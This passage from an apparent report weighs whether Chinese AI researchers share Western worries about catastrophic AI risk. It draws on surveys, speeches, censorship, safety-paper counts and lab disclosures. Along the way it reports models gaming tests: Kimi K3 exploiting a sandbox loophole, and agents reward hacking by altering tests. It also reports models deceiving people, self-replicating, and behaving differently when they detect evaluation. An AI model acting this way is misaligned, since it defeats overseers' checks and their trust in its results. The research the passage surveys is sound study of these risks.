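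These replies deal well with the suspicion that only worried people took part, but they are less convincing on whether the wording raises the numbers. In the AI Impacts results, the median probability of extinction was higher for losing control of AI than for AI advances in general, although losing control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction. Different people answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but a group with firm estimates should not produce this pattern.

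Ezra Karger and colleagues found a much larger effect among American college graduates. Some of them first saw the odds of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then gave their own estimate in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the chance of extinction from AI were nearly a million times lower than those of the other graduates. AI Impacts replies that someone who meant one in a million would have typed 0 or 1 percent, not 5. That is a fair argument against careless typing as the explanation, but people who have never thought about the probability may not have a settled belief about it.

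Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, shows how much the choice of statement can affect the impression a survey gives, even when the statements don't involve probabilities. Of 111 AI experts, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20 percent must have agreed with both. The same survey could be used to report that experts are worried or that they think the worry is exaggerated.

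If the wording raises everyone's answers equally, both regions' medians are too high, but the difference between them doesn't change. The comparison is misleading only if the wording affects one region more than the other. That could happen if, for example, respondents who rarely encounter debates about extinction rely more on cues in the question.

### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

No newer survey gives a usable comparison of researchers in China and the West. AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, but it still described the results as "coming soon" after its paper on the 2023 survey appeared in a journal in October 2025. Kauk was still using the 2023 answers in November 2026.

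*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. They judged that 18 of 24 types of risk each had more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if current practices continued. They gave the highest figure, 21.5 percent, to AI systems with dangerous capabilities. These numbers are much higher than the AI Impacts medians, partly because the survey used a lower threshold for catastrophe, which a loss of more than $100 billion could meet. Seventeen of the experts were known to be from Asia, so the margin of error for that group on an evenly split yes/no question would be about 24 percentage points.

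*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews. Participants who knew Chinese research communities reported widespread scepticism about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. One professor from China said that people on Weibo, a Chinese social network, did not think it was possible, and described Chinese AI companies as "very application oriented". In the AI Impacts survey, 53 percent of 299 respondents thought an argument for such an explosion had at least an even chance of being broadly right. The difference might be real, but the evidence of Chinese scepticism comes from a few people's impressions of their colleagues, which is much weaker than answers from the colleagues themselves.

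Kauk's study compares language models from China and the United States rather than researchers. He put the AI Impacts question to 241 models, and those from Chinese developers gave slightly higher estimates than those from American developers. For a typical answer of 10 percent, the difference would be about 2 percentage points. Kauk points out that the models' answers probably reflect their training data, including published surveys of experts, so they are not evidence of what Chinese engineers believe.

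### Four figures that seem to conflict

Four percentages from these surveys and the Chinese ones could each support a different headline about Chinese scientists.

| Figure | Question | Population | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72% (Zeng and Sun, 2021) | Does Strong AI pose an existential risk? | About 61 people in China with academic honours | Share who said yes, at any probability and any date |
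| 17% (Corvino and Li, 2024) | How worried are you that AI could eventually threaten the human race? | 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities | Share who reported concern, though published as agreement that the threat is possible |
| Median of 10% (Grace and colleagues, 2023) | How probable is extinction or similar disempowerment? | Published AI researchers with a first degree from Asia | Half gave 10 percent or more |
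| 3% (O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024) | What one thing most worries you about AI? | AI researchers worldwide, 8 percent of them in China | Share who named existential risk first |

All four could be true even of a single group. Imagine 100 researchers who give these probabilities that AI will cause an existential catastrophe:

- 28 say 1 percent or less
- 20 say between 2 and 5 percent
- 35 say 10 percent
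- 17 say 30 percent or more

The median estimate is 10 percent. If everyone whose estimate is above 1 percent agrees that AI poses an existential risk, 72 percent say yes. If only those with estimates of 30 percent or more feel worried, 17 percent report concern. Three of these 17 might name extinction as their greatest worry, while the others choose something more immediate, such as unemployment or cyberattacks.

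The example shows only that the figures are consistent. The real populations differ, and the students in particular may be less worried than published researchers. None of the four figures shows that Chinese scientists are more or less worried than Western ones. Zeng and Sun's 72 percent is not directly comparable to the 57.8 percent of AI Impacts respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance, because a yes in Zeng and Sun's survey could mean any probability. Counting every AI Impacts respondent who gave a probability above zero would raise the worldwide figure.

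Most of Zeng and Sun's honoured respondents accepted that AI poses an existential risk, which conflicts with the broader claim that eminent Chinese scientists generally dismiss it. The students' answers also conflict with the claim that China's educated elite shares Andrew Yao's fears.

### A survey that would allow a real comparison

A better survey would begin with three groups of researchers: those who work in China, those who took a first degree in China but work in the West, and those who both studied and work in the West. Most of the names would come from conference papers. The organisers should also sample from the author lists of technical reports by companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, OpenAI and Anthropic, because people in industry were only 61 percent as likely as average to answer the AI Impacts survey.

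The necessary size depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. Suppose that 40 percent of one group and 50 percent of another put the chance of a catastrophe at 10 percent or more. For an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group would need about:

7.84 × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 384 people

At the AI Impacts survey's 15 percent response rate, that means inviting about 2,600 people per group, or about 9,000 if only 4.3 percent gave usable answers. This is well within the scale of existing surveys.

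The questions should separate the five points on which scientists might agree.

| Point | Question |
|---|---|
| Existence | Could AI ever cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment? |
| Likelihood | What is the probability by 2050 of (a) more than a million deaths, (b) permanent loss of human control, (c) extinction? |
| Cause | How would you divide each probability between misuse, AI pursuing unintended goals, and other causes? |
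| Date | By what year is there an even chance that AI can do every task better than human workers? |
| Remedy | Would you support compulsory testing before release, international red lines, or a pause if other countries also paused? |

Respondents would choose between Chinese and English, except those who had studied in China and worked in the West. Most of that group would read both languages well, so the organisers could randomly assign them one, and any difference between the two halves would show an effect of translation. Half of every group would say what worries them most before seeing any mention of extinction, and the other half would answer the probability questions first, to test whether question order affects Chinese and Western researchers differently.

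A Chinese and a Western university should run the survey together and collect nothing that identifies respondents. A list experiment could check whether people in China conceal their views on slowing AI. The organisers could offer a random few much more than $50, as AI Impacts suggests, to see whether people who would otherwise ignore the survey answer differently.

The answers of researchers who studied in China and work in the West would make the results much easier to interpret. If they answered like researchers in China, education or background would be the more likely explanation for any difference between the countries. If they answered like their Western colleagues, the workplace would be the more likely explanation, although people who choose to emigrate may have had different views from the start.

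## What Chinese researchers say in speeches, interviews and the press

Speakers usually explain what they fear and what they would do about it, which survey respondents rarely do. Speeches can also show whether Chinese scientists say different things to foreign and domestic audiences. However, there are few speakers, and most of them are eminent. The public usually learns what working scientists think from other people's accounts.

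### Warnings to foreign audiences

In July 2023, Zeng Yi briefed the United Nations Security Council on AI. MIRI quotes him as saying that the risk of AI "replacing and causing the extinction of humankind" exists in both the short and the long term. He said that nobody had given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect people, and that doing so might take decades. In a March 2024 interview, he predicted that a system far more intelligent than humans would see them as humans see ants. Zeng's fear of an AI that has no reason to care about humanity is close to the Western worry about misalignment, and it doesn't depend on a terrorist or a careless operator.

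The Chinese government doesn't seem to have objected. Its ambassador told the same briefing that humanity must be able to "press the stop button" at critical moments, and the state newspaper Global Times published Zeng's text a day later.

At the end of April 2026, Zeng and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University spoke at a public meeting on Capitol Hill. Senator Bernie Sanders chaired it, and the other speakers were Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, and David Krueger of the University of Montreal. Zeng said that scientists had no practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to avoid catastrophic risk. I-AIIG's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026) reports that all four speakers considered uncontrollable AI a plausible outcome and thought current assessments might underestimate the risk. Xue heads I-AIIG, a Tsinghua institute, so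 he presumably accepts this summary.

Xue spoke mostly about policy. He described Chinese regulation as learning by doing, in which broad principles come first and targeted rules follow as the technology develops. He also proposed "safe zones" in which American and Chinese researchers could work together on safety technology, recognise each other's standards and monitor risks. China's government also wants cooperation with the United States on AI, so someone who thought extinction far-fetched could have proposed the same thing. The event is better evidence of Zeng's beliefs than of Xue's, although Xue did agree to appear at a meeting with "Existential Risks" in its title.

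### Talks in Chinese

Logogram collected statements by three other scientists, Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo, mostly from Chinese-language sources. Many were speeches to entirely Chinese audiences, and nobody had promoted them in English, so the speakers were probably not trying to convince foreigners that China cares about safety.

Huang wrote about machines that surpass the human brain as early as 2015. He hoped then that such a "superbrain" would be less narrow-minded than people, but admitted that humanity might meet either angels or devils. More recently he has said that AI is frightening because it learns almost everything and is thousands of times faster than people. He separates sudden dangers, which everyone notices at once, as with the first atomic bomb, from gradual ones, such as pollution by chemical fertiliser. He counts the flood of low-quality AI text among the gradual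 dangers.

Huang has consistently forecast AGI for around 2045. In 2024 he said AI would be able to do anything humans can within twenty years, and asked what would be left for people to do. He wants society to invest as much in responding to the risks as in developing AI, though he doubts it will. He also describes AGI as a future guardian of civilisation that could help people overcome the limits of the human body.

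Zhou mainly worries that safety research is falling behind. His "AI-45° Law" holds that safety and capability should advance equally, so that a graph of one against the other would rise at 45 degrees. Zhou introduced the idea in a speech soon after METR, an American group that evaluates AI models, published a similar graph. Logogram suspects that METR influenced him. If so, a Western idea persuaded Zhou, and he did not reach the same conclusion independently.

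Zhang Bo has focused on the defects of existing systems. Before ChatGPT, he called the unreliability of neural networks an immediate worry and pointed to biased algorithms and fraud using fake video. In 2022 he dismissed the danger that people would use AI to create weapons. He has also said that humans will lose control of machines more intelligent than they are, and that such machines should be restricted. He thinks intelligence conflicts with control because a completely obedient machine cannot have the initiative that intelligence requires. If he is right, better engineering could reduce the danger but not remove it. Zhang is chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security products, so he has a commercial reason to emphasise such problems.

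In June 2025, Andrew Yao warned more specifically that large models would deceive people once they became intelligent enough, and called for attention to "existential risks", according to a South China Morning Post report that MIRI cites. Deception was the main subject of the IDAIS meeting that Yao's institute co-hosted in Shanghai a month later.

| Speaker | Setting | Danger he describes | Response he wants |
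|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng Yi | UN Security Council, US Congress | Superintelligence with no reason to protect humans | Proof of safety, which nobody yet has |
| Xue Lan | US Congress | Uncontrollable AI, in a view shared with the other speakers | Joint US–China work on safety |
| Huang Tiejun | Mostly Chinese audiences | Machines far faster and more knowledgeable than people | Stronger defences |
| Zhou Bowen | Mostly Chinese audiences | Safety research that lags behind capability | Equal progress on both |
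| Zhang Bo | Mostly Chinese audiences | Unreliable systems now, loss of control later | Evaluation, supervision and law |
| Andrew Yao | Reported in a Hong Kong newspaper | Models that deceive people | Attention to existential risk |

### Does the message change with the audience?

The speeches abroad were blunter about extinction. The Chinese talks also included warnings of lost control and catastrophe, but they were more hopeful in tone about what AI could do and included more discussion of faults in today's systems. This difference may come from the speakers rather than from scientists adjusting their warnings for foreign audiences, because Zeng and Xue gave the speeches abroad, while Huang, Zhou and Zhang gave most of the Chinese ones.

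A fairer test is to compare what the same person says to Chinese and foreign audiences, and neither Huang nor Zeng seems to hide his concern in China. Huang signed the Future of Life Institute's pause letter in 2023, and in a Chinese interview two years later he credited it with delaying GPT-5. That claim is implausible, since OpenAI had released several other major models in the meantime, but it suggests he wasn't embarrassed to have signed. Zeng asked Chinese respondents about existential risk in his 2021 survey, two years before he raised it at the UN.

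Warnings that scientists give abroad also reach China. Duff (2026), in *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, found that several Chinese sites carried a prominent commentary on the Sanders meeting in Washington that emphasised existential risk and the senator's proposal for a treaty like those on nuclear weapons.

Even so, public warnings may exaggerate how much a scientist worries. Logogram thinks some Chinese experts may discuss safety partly to join a supposed global class of far-sighted technologists, and that this is most likely when their interest is recent and shallow. This is a poor explanation for Huang, who raised the subject in 2015, before it was fashionable.

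Some of the views are vague, which is a more basic problem for anyone looking for agreement. Logogram points out that a 2021 paper on the risks of AGI, co-written by Huang, sometimes uses "consciousness" to mean the ability to learn efficiently and sometimes to mean the ability to escape control. The paper recommends developing the first and warns against the second. A Western researcher could agree or disagree with either claim, but has to guess which meaning applies.

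### Working scientists at second hand

The reports of widespread Chinese scepticism about an intelligence explosion come from *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by Field, Douglas and Krueger. They invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Of the 25, seven had written papers on related subjects, eight had taken part in relevant conference workshops, and ten came through personal contacts or other participants' recommendations.

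Eleven of the 25 worked or had worked at a "frontier" company, which Field and colleagues defined as xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. The definition excludes DeepSeek and Alibaba. The evidence about China is therefore second-hand, and Field and colleagues call their international comparisons speculative.

The only participant quoted on Chinese opinion, a professor from China describing reactions on Weibo, first said that people there "don't think it's possible" and then that they think it is "years ahead". These beliefs differ, because someone who thinks it is years ahead disagrees only about the date and does not reject the danger altogether. Weibo users are also not necessarily AI researchers.

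The professor was evidently worried, despite believing that most compatriots were not. Elsewhere in the interview, he or she predicted that companies would try to remove humans from AI research "by all means" once people became the bottleneck, and that researchers would become irrelevant.

It is also unclear whether this scepticism is particularly Chinese. Participants familiar with Germany and Britain described something similar, and Western academics said that colleagues might treat anyone who talked about an intelligence explosion as a crackpot. But researchers at the frontier companies discussed it regularly, with their managers' encouragement. The main division may therefore be between a few American companies and almost everyone else. Comparing Chinese professors with Anthropic's staff would make the national difference look larger than comparing them with Western professors.

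Chinese researchers may also imagine a different route to powerful AI. In ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab finds that company founders, academics and scientists close to the state describe similar routes, in which AI learns from images, sound and the physical world as well as from text. Yan Junjie, who runs the model developer MiniMax, considers AGI inherently multimodal, meaning it must handle several of these kinds of input.

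A sudden intelligence explosion is harder to imagine if AI has to learn by handling physical objects. A program that improves itself only by writing code can run thousands of experiments overnight, but a robot must wait for the objects to move. A researcher could therefore expect AI to improve itself and still reject an intelligence explosion. That researcher would be counted as a sceptic in a survey that mentioned only rapid self-improvement. Qian thinks each country's vision reflects its strengths, since China has many robot manufacturers but too few advanced chips.

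More recent reports suggest that attitudes in Chinese companies are changing, or that outsiders had misjudged them. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, cites a leaked transcript of a closed investor meeting in May 2026 that shows DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was clearly committed to building AGI. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank in Washington, told Thompson that Chinese companies take AGI and recursive self-improvement more seriously than most people believe. He said they see themselves as fast followers who can reuse American work on alignment and security. If so, their silence about those problems may mean they expect others to solve them.

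In November 2026, jacquesthibs reported that Tencent's chief AI scientist had called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". His impression was that Chinese companies now expect AI to match humans but have not seriously considered AI far more capable than humans. That would help explain why they are ambitious but not frightened, because arguments about extinction mostly concern systems that people could no longer outwit. This is one observer's impression, and engineers at these companies may not share their leaders' views.

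### Are Chinese models too weak to frighten anyone?

In September 2026, after several heads of American companies had called for slower development, Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said that Chinese developers may not be able to feel the "type of risk from AI" that the Americans can. According to Reuters' *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet* (2026), he reasoned that American companies have so much computing power that perhaps only they know how advanced their models are. He said Chinese developers might need to "speed up their pace" until they could feel the risks too.

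*华为徐直军回应“美国同行呼吁放缓AI开发”* (IT之家, 2026), a report on a Chinese technology site, gives a fuller version of Xu's response, taken from the transcript Huawei published in October. Xu added that most Chinese models are open-source, which makes their progress relatively visible, and that developers need to balance progress against risk. *‘Speed up their pace’* (Stan, 2026) reports that an Oxford researcher agreed with Xu's premise.

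Xu suggested that Chinese and American developers have seen different evidence and might agree if they saw the same. He did not deny the danger. If he is right, concern among Chinese developers should rise as their models catch up. If it stays low once Chinese models can do what worried the American companies, something other than capability must explain the difference.

Some evidence already suggests that Chinese models are capable enough to show such behaviour. Thorbecke reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, exploited a loophole in a sandbox, a closed environment for testing software, during a cybersecurity test. A paper that Liang co-wrote at DeepSeek also calls the behaviour of AI agents, systems that act with little supervision, "untrustworthy". Chinese companies are investing heavily in agents. Neither example is a catastrophe, but both involve the kind of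 behaviour that alarmed American developers.

Xu's advice is also harder to accept than his premise. Chinese scientists can read American test results without building an equally dangerous model, and Yao and Zeng became worried without running one. His company, Huawei, is the main Chinese supplier of computing equipment for training advanced AI and would profit from a faster race, though Reuters reports that it already can't meet demand. Xu is an executive guessing at what Chinese developers perceive, and asking them would give better evidence.

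### What censorship removes

People can also stay silent out of fear. Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China’s AI Debate*, argues that public debate about AI in China is quiet because of "control, not consent". Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua, criticised facial recognition in the Beijing subway and later warned about state surveillance and a national digital identity system. The authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account, and state media attacked her. Censors have also removed articles that urged the government to allow foreign AI tools or predicted that AI would lower the quality of creative work.

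Company founders have their own reasons to be careful about what they say. Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, largely vanished from public view for five years after criticising financial regulators. Wang, a human rights researcher, thinks such cases have taught Chinese founders to leave the big questions about AI to the state. When interviewers ask the head of the robot maker Unitree why he builds humanoid robots, he always answers that it makes money, which doesn't reveal whether he worries about AI.

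None of Wang's examples of censorship involves a warning about extinction, and she notes that people do voice concern about jobs and fraud in public, especially when they present it as responsible governance. The New York Times found that censors had also removed posts about crashes involving self-driving cars. Unlike a future superintelligence, the censored subjects are awkward for the authorities because they involve state power, official policy or accidents that have already happened.

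Duff's study of 61 mainland Chinese sources supports this distinction. The sources discussed four Western essays that predict superintelligent AI within a few years. One of these, *AI 2027*, is a scenario in which American and Chinese developers race to build superintelligence. Another, by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, covers the dangers of powerful AI and describes the Chinese Communist Party as a threat.

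Most of what the Chinese versions left out concerned China. Competition between China and the United States is central to all four essays, but only 43 percent of the sources mentioned it. The share was 60 percent for *AI 2027* and 18 percent for Amodei's essay. One popular WeChat account summarised the timeline of *AI 2027* without the events involving China. A financial news provider translated nearly all of Amodei's essay but left out the paragraph that singles out the Communist Party. A recruitment company's translation replaced the party with "large state entities".

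The cuts left in the warnings about losing control. Since the original essays are freely accessible in China and some sources did discuss the rivalry, Duff thinks editors and contributors mostly made the cuts without instructions from the state. Some may have thought their readers cared more about technology than about geopolitics.

Chinese state media sometimes print the most extreme warnings too. Cowhig (2026), in *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*, translated a September 2026 Global Times report on three Anthropic researchers who feared AI could destroy humanity within the decade. Editors may find it easier to publish such fears when an American expresses them about American technology.

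As with the surveys, political pressure probably hides support for slowing AI more than it hides belief in the danger. If some Chinese scientists privately want a slowdown, Chinese and Western scientists disagree less about remedies than public sources suggest.

Coverage also doesn't imply agreement. About 85 percent of Duff's sources took no position on the essay they described. The pieces on *AI 2027* probably had more than a million views in total, as did those on Amodei's essay. Chinese readers therefore know the arguments, but they may not accept them.

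### Reporters' sources and collections of quotations

Readers outside China also depend on whom reporters choose to ask. The New York Times article on the absence of Chinese "doomers" names a film director, a professor who studies the digital economy, a technology writer and the founder of a video game company, but no AI researcher. It cites a KPMG poll of the public in which 69 percent of Chinese respondents and 35 percent of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks.

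Reporters who do get inside the laboratories may still not hear engineers' doubts about safety. *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* warns that the people the visitors met were doing their best to make a good impression. The Beijing News, a Chinese newspaper, then presented the visit as proof to foreign experts that China could innovate. An engineer with doubts had little reason to share them during such a visit, and employers were unlikely to choose that engineer to meet the guests.

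MIRI's memo contains several clear quotations from people in China about AI catastrophe. Any one of them is enough to refute Jensen Huang's claim that nobody there talks about AI doom. Huang, who runs the American chipmaker Nvidia, made the claim in September 2026, as IT之家 reported. In a congressional hearing in 2025, the American defence analyst Thomas Mahnken said he suspected that there was "no parallel conversation" in China about the risks.

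A collection of quotations can't show how common a view is, however. Suppose that 300 Chinese scientists are prominent enough for newspapers to quote, and that every worried one says so in public. If each had only a 1 percent chance of being worried, independently of the others, the chance of finding at least one would still be:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95, or 95 percent

If each had a 50 percent chance, finding one would be practically certain. A collector would almost certainly succeed in both cases, so success hardly helps tell them apart.

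As with signatures, the number of people matters more than the number of quotations. MIRI's memo has 13 main entries. Eight concern Chinese leaders, diplomats, official bodies or an international declaration that China signed. The other five concern the safety network CnAISDA or people outside government, and Zeng appears in four of them. Yao is the only other AI scientist the memo quotes. It also includes Xue, who studies policy, and Xiao Qian, who works on international security.

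MIRI compiled the memo to show that China is willing to coordinate, so it had no reason to include people who disagree. It updated the memo in October 2026, almost four weeks after Xu's remark, and did not mention him. Logogram was also deliberately selective, choosing three of the scientists who speak most about safety. Someone could as easily compile the opposite list, starting with Xu and Gao Wen, who described AGI as distant.

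Someone collecting statements could avoid much of this bias by choosing the people before searching for what they have said. The list might include the director of every major Chinese AI laboratory and the chief scientist of every leading developer. The collector would then search Chinese and English sources for each person's statements on catastrophic risk, and record dismissals and silences as carefully as warnings. This would show what share of the people listed had warned of catastrophe, although the list would cover only prominent people and censorship would still affect the results.

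## What Chinese laboratories study, test and publish

Testing an AI model for dangerous abilities takes staff time and computing power, and a bad result can delay a release. Signing a statement or giving a speech takes much less effort and risks less, so what laboratories do can be better evidence of what their researchers believe. Papers and test results also come from doctoral students and engineers, whom reporters rarely quote.

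### Counting safety papers

Concordia AI keeps a database of Chinese research on the safety of frontier AI. According to its report *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), it included only research on large models or AI models for scientific work, with substantial contributions from Chinese authors. This left out safety research on smaller models, including much of the work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

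The 2024 report gives monthly averages. Concordia published the latest edition in July 2026, and EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) gives figures from it for two individual months.

| Period | Chinese frontier-safety papers per month |
|---|---|
| About April to October 2023 | 6 |
| About November 2023 to April 2024 | Nearly 15 |
| June 2025 | About 36 |
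| April 2026 | 57 |

Output rose more than ninefold in about three years. Conference deadlines can concentrate papers in particular months, so the growth between the last two figures is less certain.

The number of key research groups also grew, from 11 in 2024 to 28 by July 2026. The 2024 figure was down from 13, but that year Concordia began counting a group only if one of its senior researchers had guided at least three of the papers. Of the 28 groups, 20 were at universities. Shanghai AI Laboratory co-wrote about a tenth of the papers. The counts therefore mostly reflect academics, who are working scientists but do not build China's leading commercial models.

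Many of these papers have little to do with catastrophe. The database includes research on watermarks for AI-generated text and on detecting fake video, which someone could study without believing that AI could kill people. One of the 11 groups in 2024 belonged to Microsoft, which runs a research laboratory in Beijing.

Concordia's database covers only Chinese papers, so it cannot show whether China's output has grown faster than the West's and narrowed the gap. For Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, the American podcaster Nathan Labenz asked AI chatbots how many safety papers appear in the United States and other English-speaking countries. Their estimates ranged from 50 to a few hundred a month. China would already be publishing more if the true figure were 50, but about a fifth as much if it were 300.

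Chinese output of papers that met Concordia's criteria rose by 58 percent between June 2025 and April 2026, but the gap with Western output may still have widened. If Western researchers published 150 such papers in June 2025 and their output grew at the same rate, the gap grew from 114 papers a month to about 180. A fair comparison would apply the same criteria to both groups. It would also report safety papers as a share of all papers on large models, because a group that publishes more papers overall will publish more about safety.

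### What the papers study

The papers' subjects are better evidence of agreement than their number. Labenz lists Chinese papers on deception, AI systems that copy themselves, and models that behave differently when they detect a test. A 2026 paper on "moral indifference" in language models argues that current alignment methods can make a model comply on the surface while its internal representations remain unaligned. Western researchers give a similar account of how misalignment could go unnoticed, so the paper's Chinese authors seem to share their view of the cause as well as their general concern.

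They reached this view partly by drawing on Western research. In July 2026 Labenz attended the launch of an AI safety hub at Tsinghua University, where Chinese researchers credited Apollo Research, METR and other Western groups on their slides. A paper that Zhou Bowen supervised at Shanghai AI Laboratory cites a Western research agenda in its opening paragraph. Borrowing ideas is normal in science and doesn't make the researchers less sincere. Labenz picked these papers to show their resemblance to Western work, so they may not be typical of the 50 or so that appear each month.

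Researchers can also study these dangers without talking much about extinction. Labenz asked a professor who had published extensively on AI safety whether colleagues talked over lunch about how likely each of them thought doom was. The professor said no, and asked whether Americans really did that.

### Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework and tests

In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks, intended as an example for other developers. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Before training a model, a developer predicts its abilities using scaling laws, which relate performance to computing power and data. The developer tests the model before release and monitors it afterwards. A model that approaches a "yellow line" needs stronger protections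 and more oversight before work continues. If the model crosses a "red line", the developer may have to restrict further development or release.

The framework sets detailed thresholds for cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. For example, a model crosses a biological red line if it makes harmful agents easier to acquire and spread. The European Union's code of practice and California's law on frontier AI cover the same three dangers. The European code also covers harmful manipulation, which Concordia tests AI models for as well.

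This close match results partly from borrowing. Zhang and colleagues show that the framework resembles the safety policies of leading Western companies. They want Chinese regulators to make such policies compulsory, so they have some reason to emphasise the resemblance, but the categories do match.

According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, the laboratory also published test results. The newsletter Import AI describes what appears to be the same study, which covered about 20 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The researchers found that AI posed some real risk of helping people make weapons of mass destruction. They also saw early signs that models could replicate themselves, deceive people and do AI research. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, were generally more capable and less safe.

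Western laboratories had reported similar results, so Chinese and Western testers seem to agree on what the models of 2025 could do. Haas considered this kind of shared standard for evidence important. The testers could still disagree about what future models will do and how likely a catastrophe is.

Concordia AI has continued to test models from both countries. In May 2026, its *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety from loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its measures of risk had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

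Shanghai AI Laboratory is an unusual developer. It has state backing, and its director, Zhou, chairs a national working group on AI safety standards, according to AI Safety in China. Publishing a risk framework fits his official role and is weak evidence of what engineers at DeepSeek or Alibaba think.

### What companies disclose

Chinese companies publish much less about safety. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the developers published model-specific safety results for only 31 of them, and for only nine by the launch date. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 models, although the companies may have tested some privately.

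A developer can look worse when published safety tests are counted by model rather than by company. If a company releases 40 versions of a model and publishes tests only for the most capable one, 2.5 percent of its releases have published results, but the other versions may add little danger. Labenz reports that Concordia reviewed ten major Chinese companies and found that five had published a safety evaluation with a recent model. Those five did not do so for every release.

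Many more companies have promised to test their models. Zhang and colleagues report that 17 Chinese companies, including Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance, signed commitments in December 2024 to assess the safety of their models before release and keep testing them afterwards. An updated version in July 2025 put more emphasis on misuse in high-risk fields. Five other companies signed it, but DeepSeek did not.

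Zhipu, now Z.ai, also signed the international Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?*. Signatories were supposed to publish a framework for managing severe risks, but Labenz found in July 2026 that the Chinese companies still had not. A year earlier, AI Frontiers had described compliance as patchy worldwide.

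Some Chinese companies took further steps in 2026. Z.ai released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, and *The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety* (Inferential Gap, 2026) described Z.ai's investment in interpretability as a "billion-dollar" bet. Concordia AI's newsletter reported that ByteDance had created a safety department and that Moonshot was curbing cyber offence in Kimi. A staged release is stronger evidence of concern than a pledge, because it delays some of the benefits of launching a model.

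The Western record is uneven too. The table shows Labenz's July 2026 comparison, which includes resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions).

| Practice | Chinese developers | Western developers |
|---|---|---|
| Published risk framework | Shanghai AI Laboratory, but none of the companies that signed in Seoul | Anthropic and Meta, among others |
| Safety results with new models | Five of ten major companies, for some releases | OpenAI and Anthropic more consistently |
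| Resistance to jailbreaks | Weakest | OpenAI and Anthropic strongest, with Google and xAI in between |

Labenz thinks most of the reported difference between the countries would disappear if the comparison left out OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic sponsored his podcast, but FAR.AI and Concordia ranked the models in much the same order. Attitudes to an intelligence explosion seemed to divide the same way.

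Even the leading Western companies have gaps. Labenz points out that Anthropic has dropped the firm if-then commitments from its safety policy. Stanford's 2026 AI Index found that most frontier models report no results on common benchmarks for fairness, security and human agency, according to AI News. Fudan University, summarizing the same report, says that developers' average score on a transparency index fell from 58 to 40. These measures are too broad to show how many Western companies test for catastrophic dangers.

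Tests of a model can also miss some of a Chinese company's precautions. While using Chinese apps, Labenz sometimes saw an answer begin to appear and then vanish because a separate filter had blocked it. Chinese regulators mainly supervise the services companies offer the public, which gives companies a reason to put effort into such filters. However, anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the filters.

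### DeepSeek's paper on untrustworthy agents

DeepSeek's 2026 paper on "untrustworthy" agents, which Thorbecke describes, is unusual because the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is a co-author. Company heads have little commercial reason to criticise a technology their industry is investing heavily in, so Liang probably considers the problem real.

It is less clear that he considers it catastrophic. An agent might be untrustworthy because it makes mistakes, because an attacker can take it over, or because it pursues a goal nobody intended. Only the last is misalignment. Concordia's newsletter reported in October 2026 that DeepSeek was trying to reduce reward hacking by agents, in which a system earns a high score without doing the task, for example by altering a test so that faulty software passes.

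Western safety researchers worry about reward hacking because a more powerful system might cheat in ways that people can't detect or stop. But a company would want to prevent it anyway, since customers will not pay for an agent that fakes its results. DeepSeek's work is therefore good evidence that Chinese and Western developers see the same problem in current agents, but weak evidence that they agree about catastrophic risk.

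DeepSeek's unpublished tests may reveal more about its concerns than what it publishes. Zhang and colleagues cite a report that the company tested whether its models could replicate themselves and carry out cyberattacks, but did not publish the results. Unpublished tests don't improve a company's reputation, and Chinese rules on testing mostly cover content and ordinary security. If the report is right, someone at DeepSeek thought these dangers were worth checking, although officials may have asked for the tests.

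### Self-improvement under other names

Outsiders can overlook relevant Chinese research because it goes by a different name. In ChinaTalk, Zilan Qian argues that some Chinese laboratories already do what American companies would call recursive self-improvement, without using the term or its Chinese equivalent (递归自我改进).

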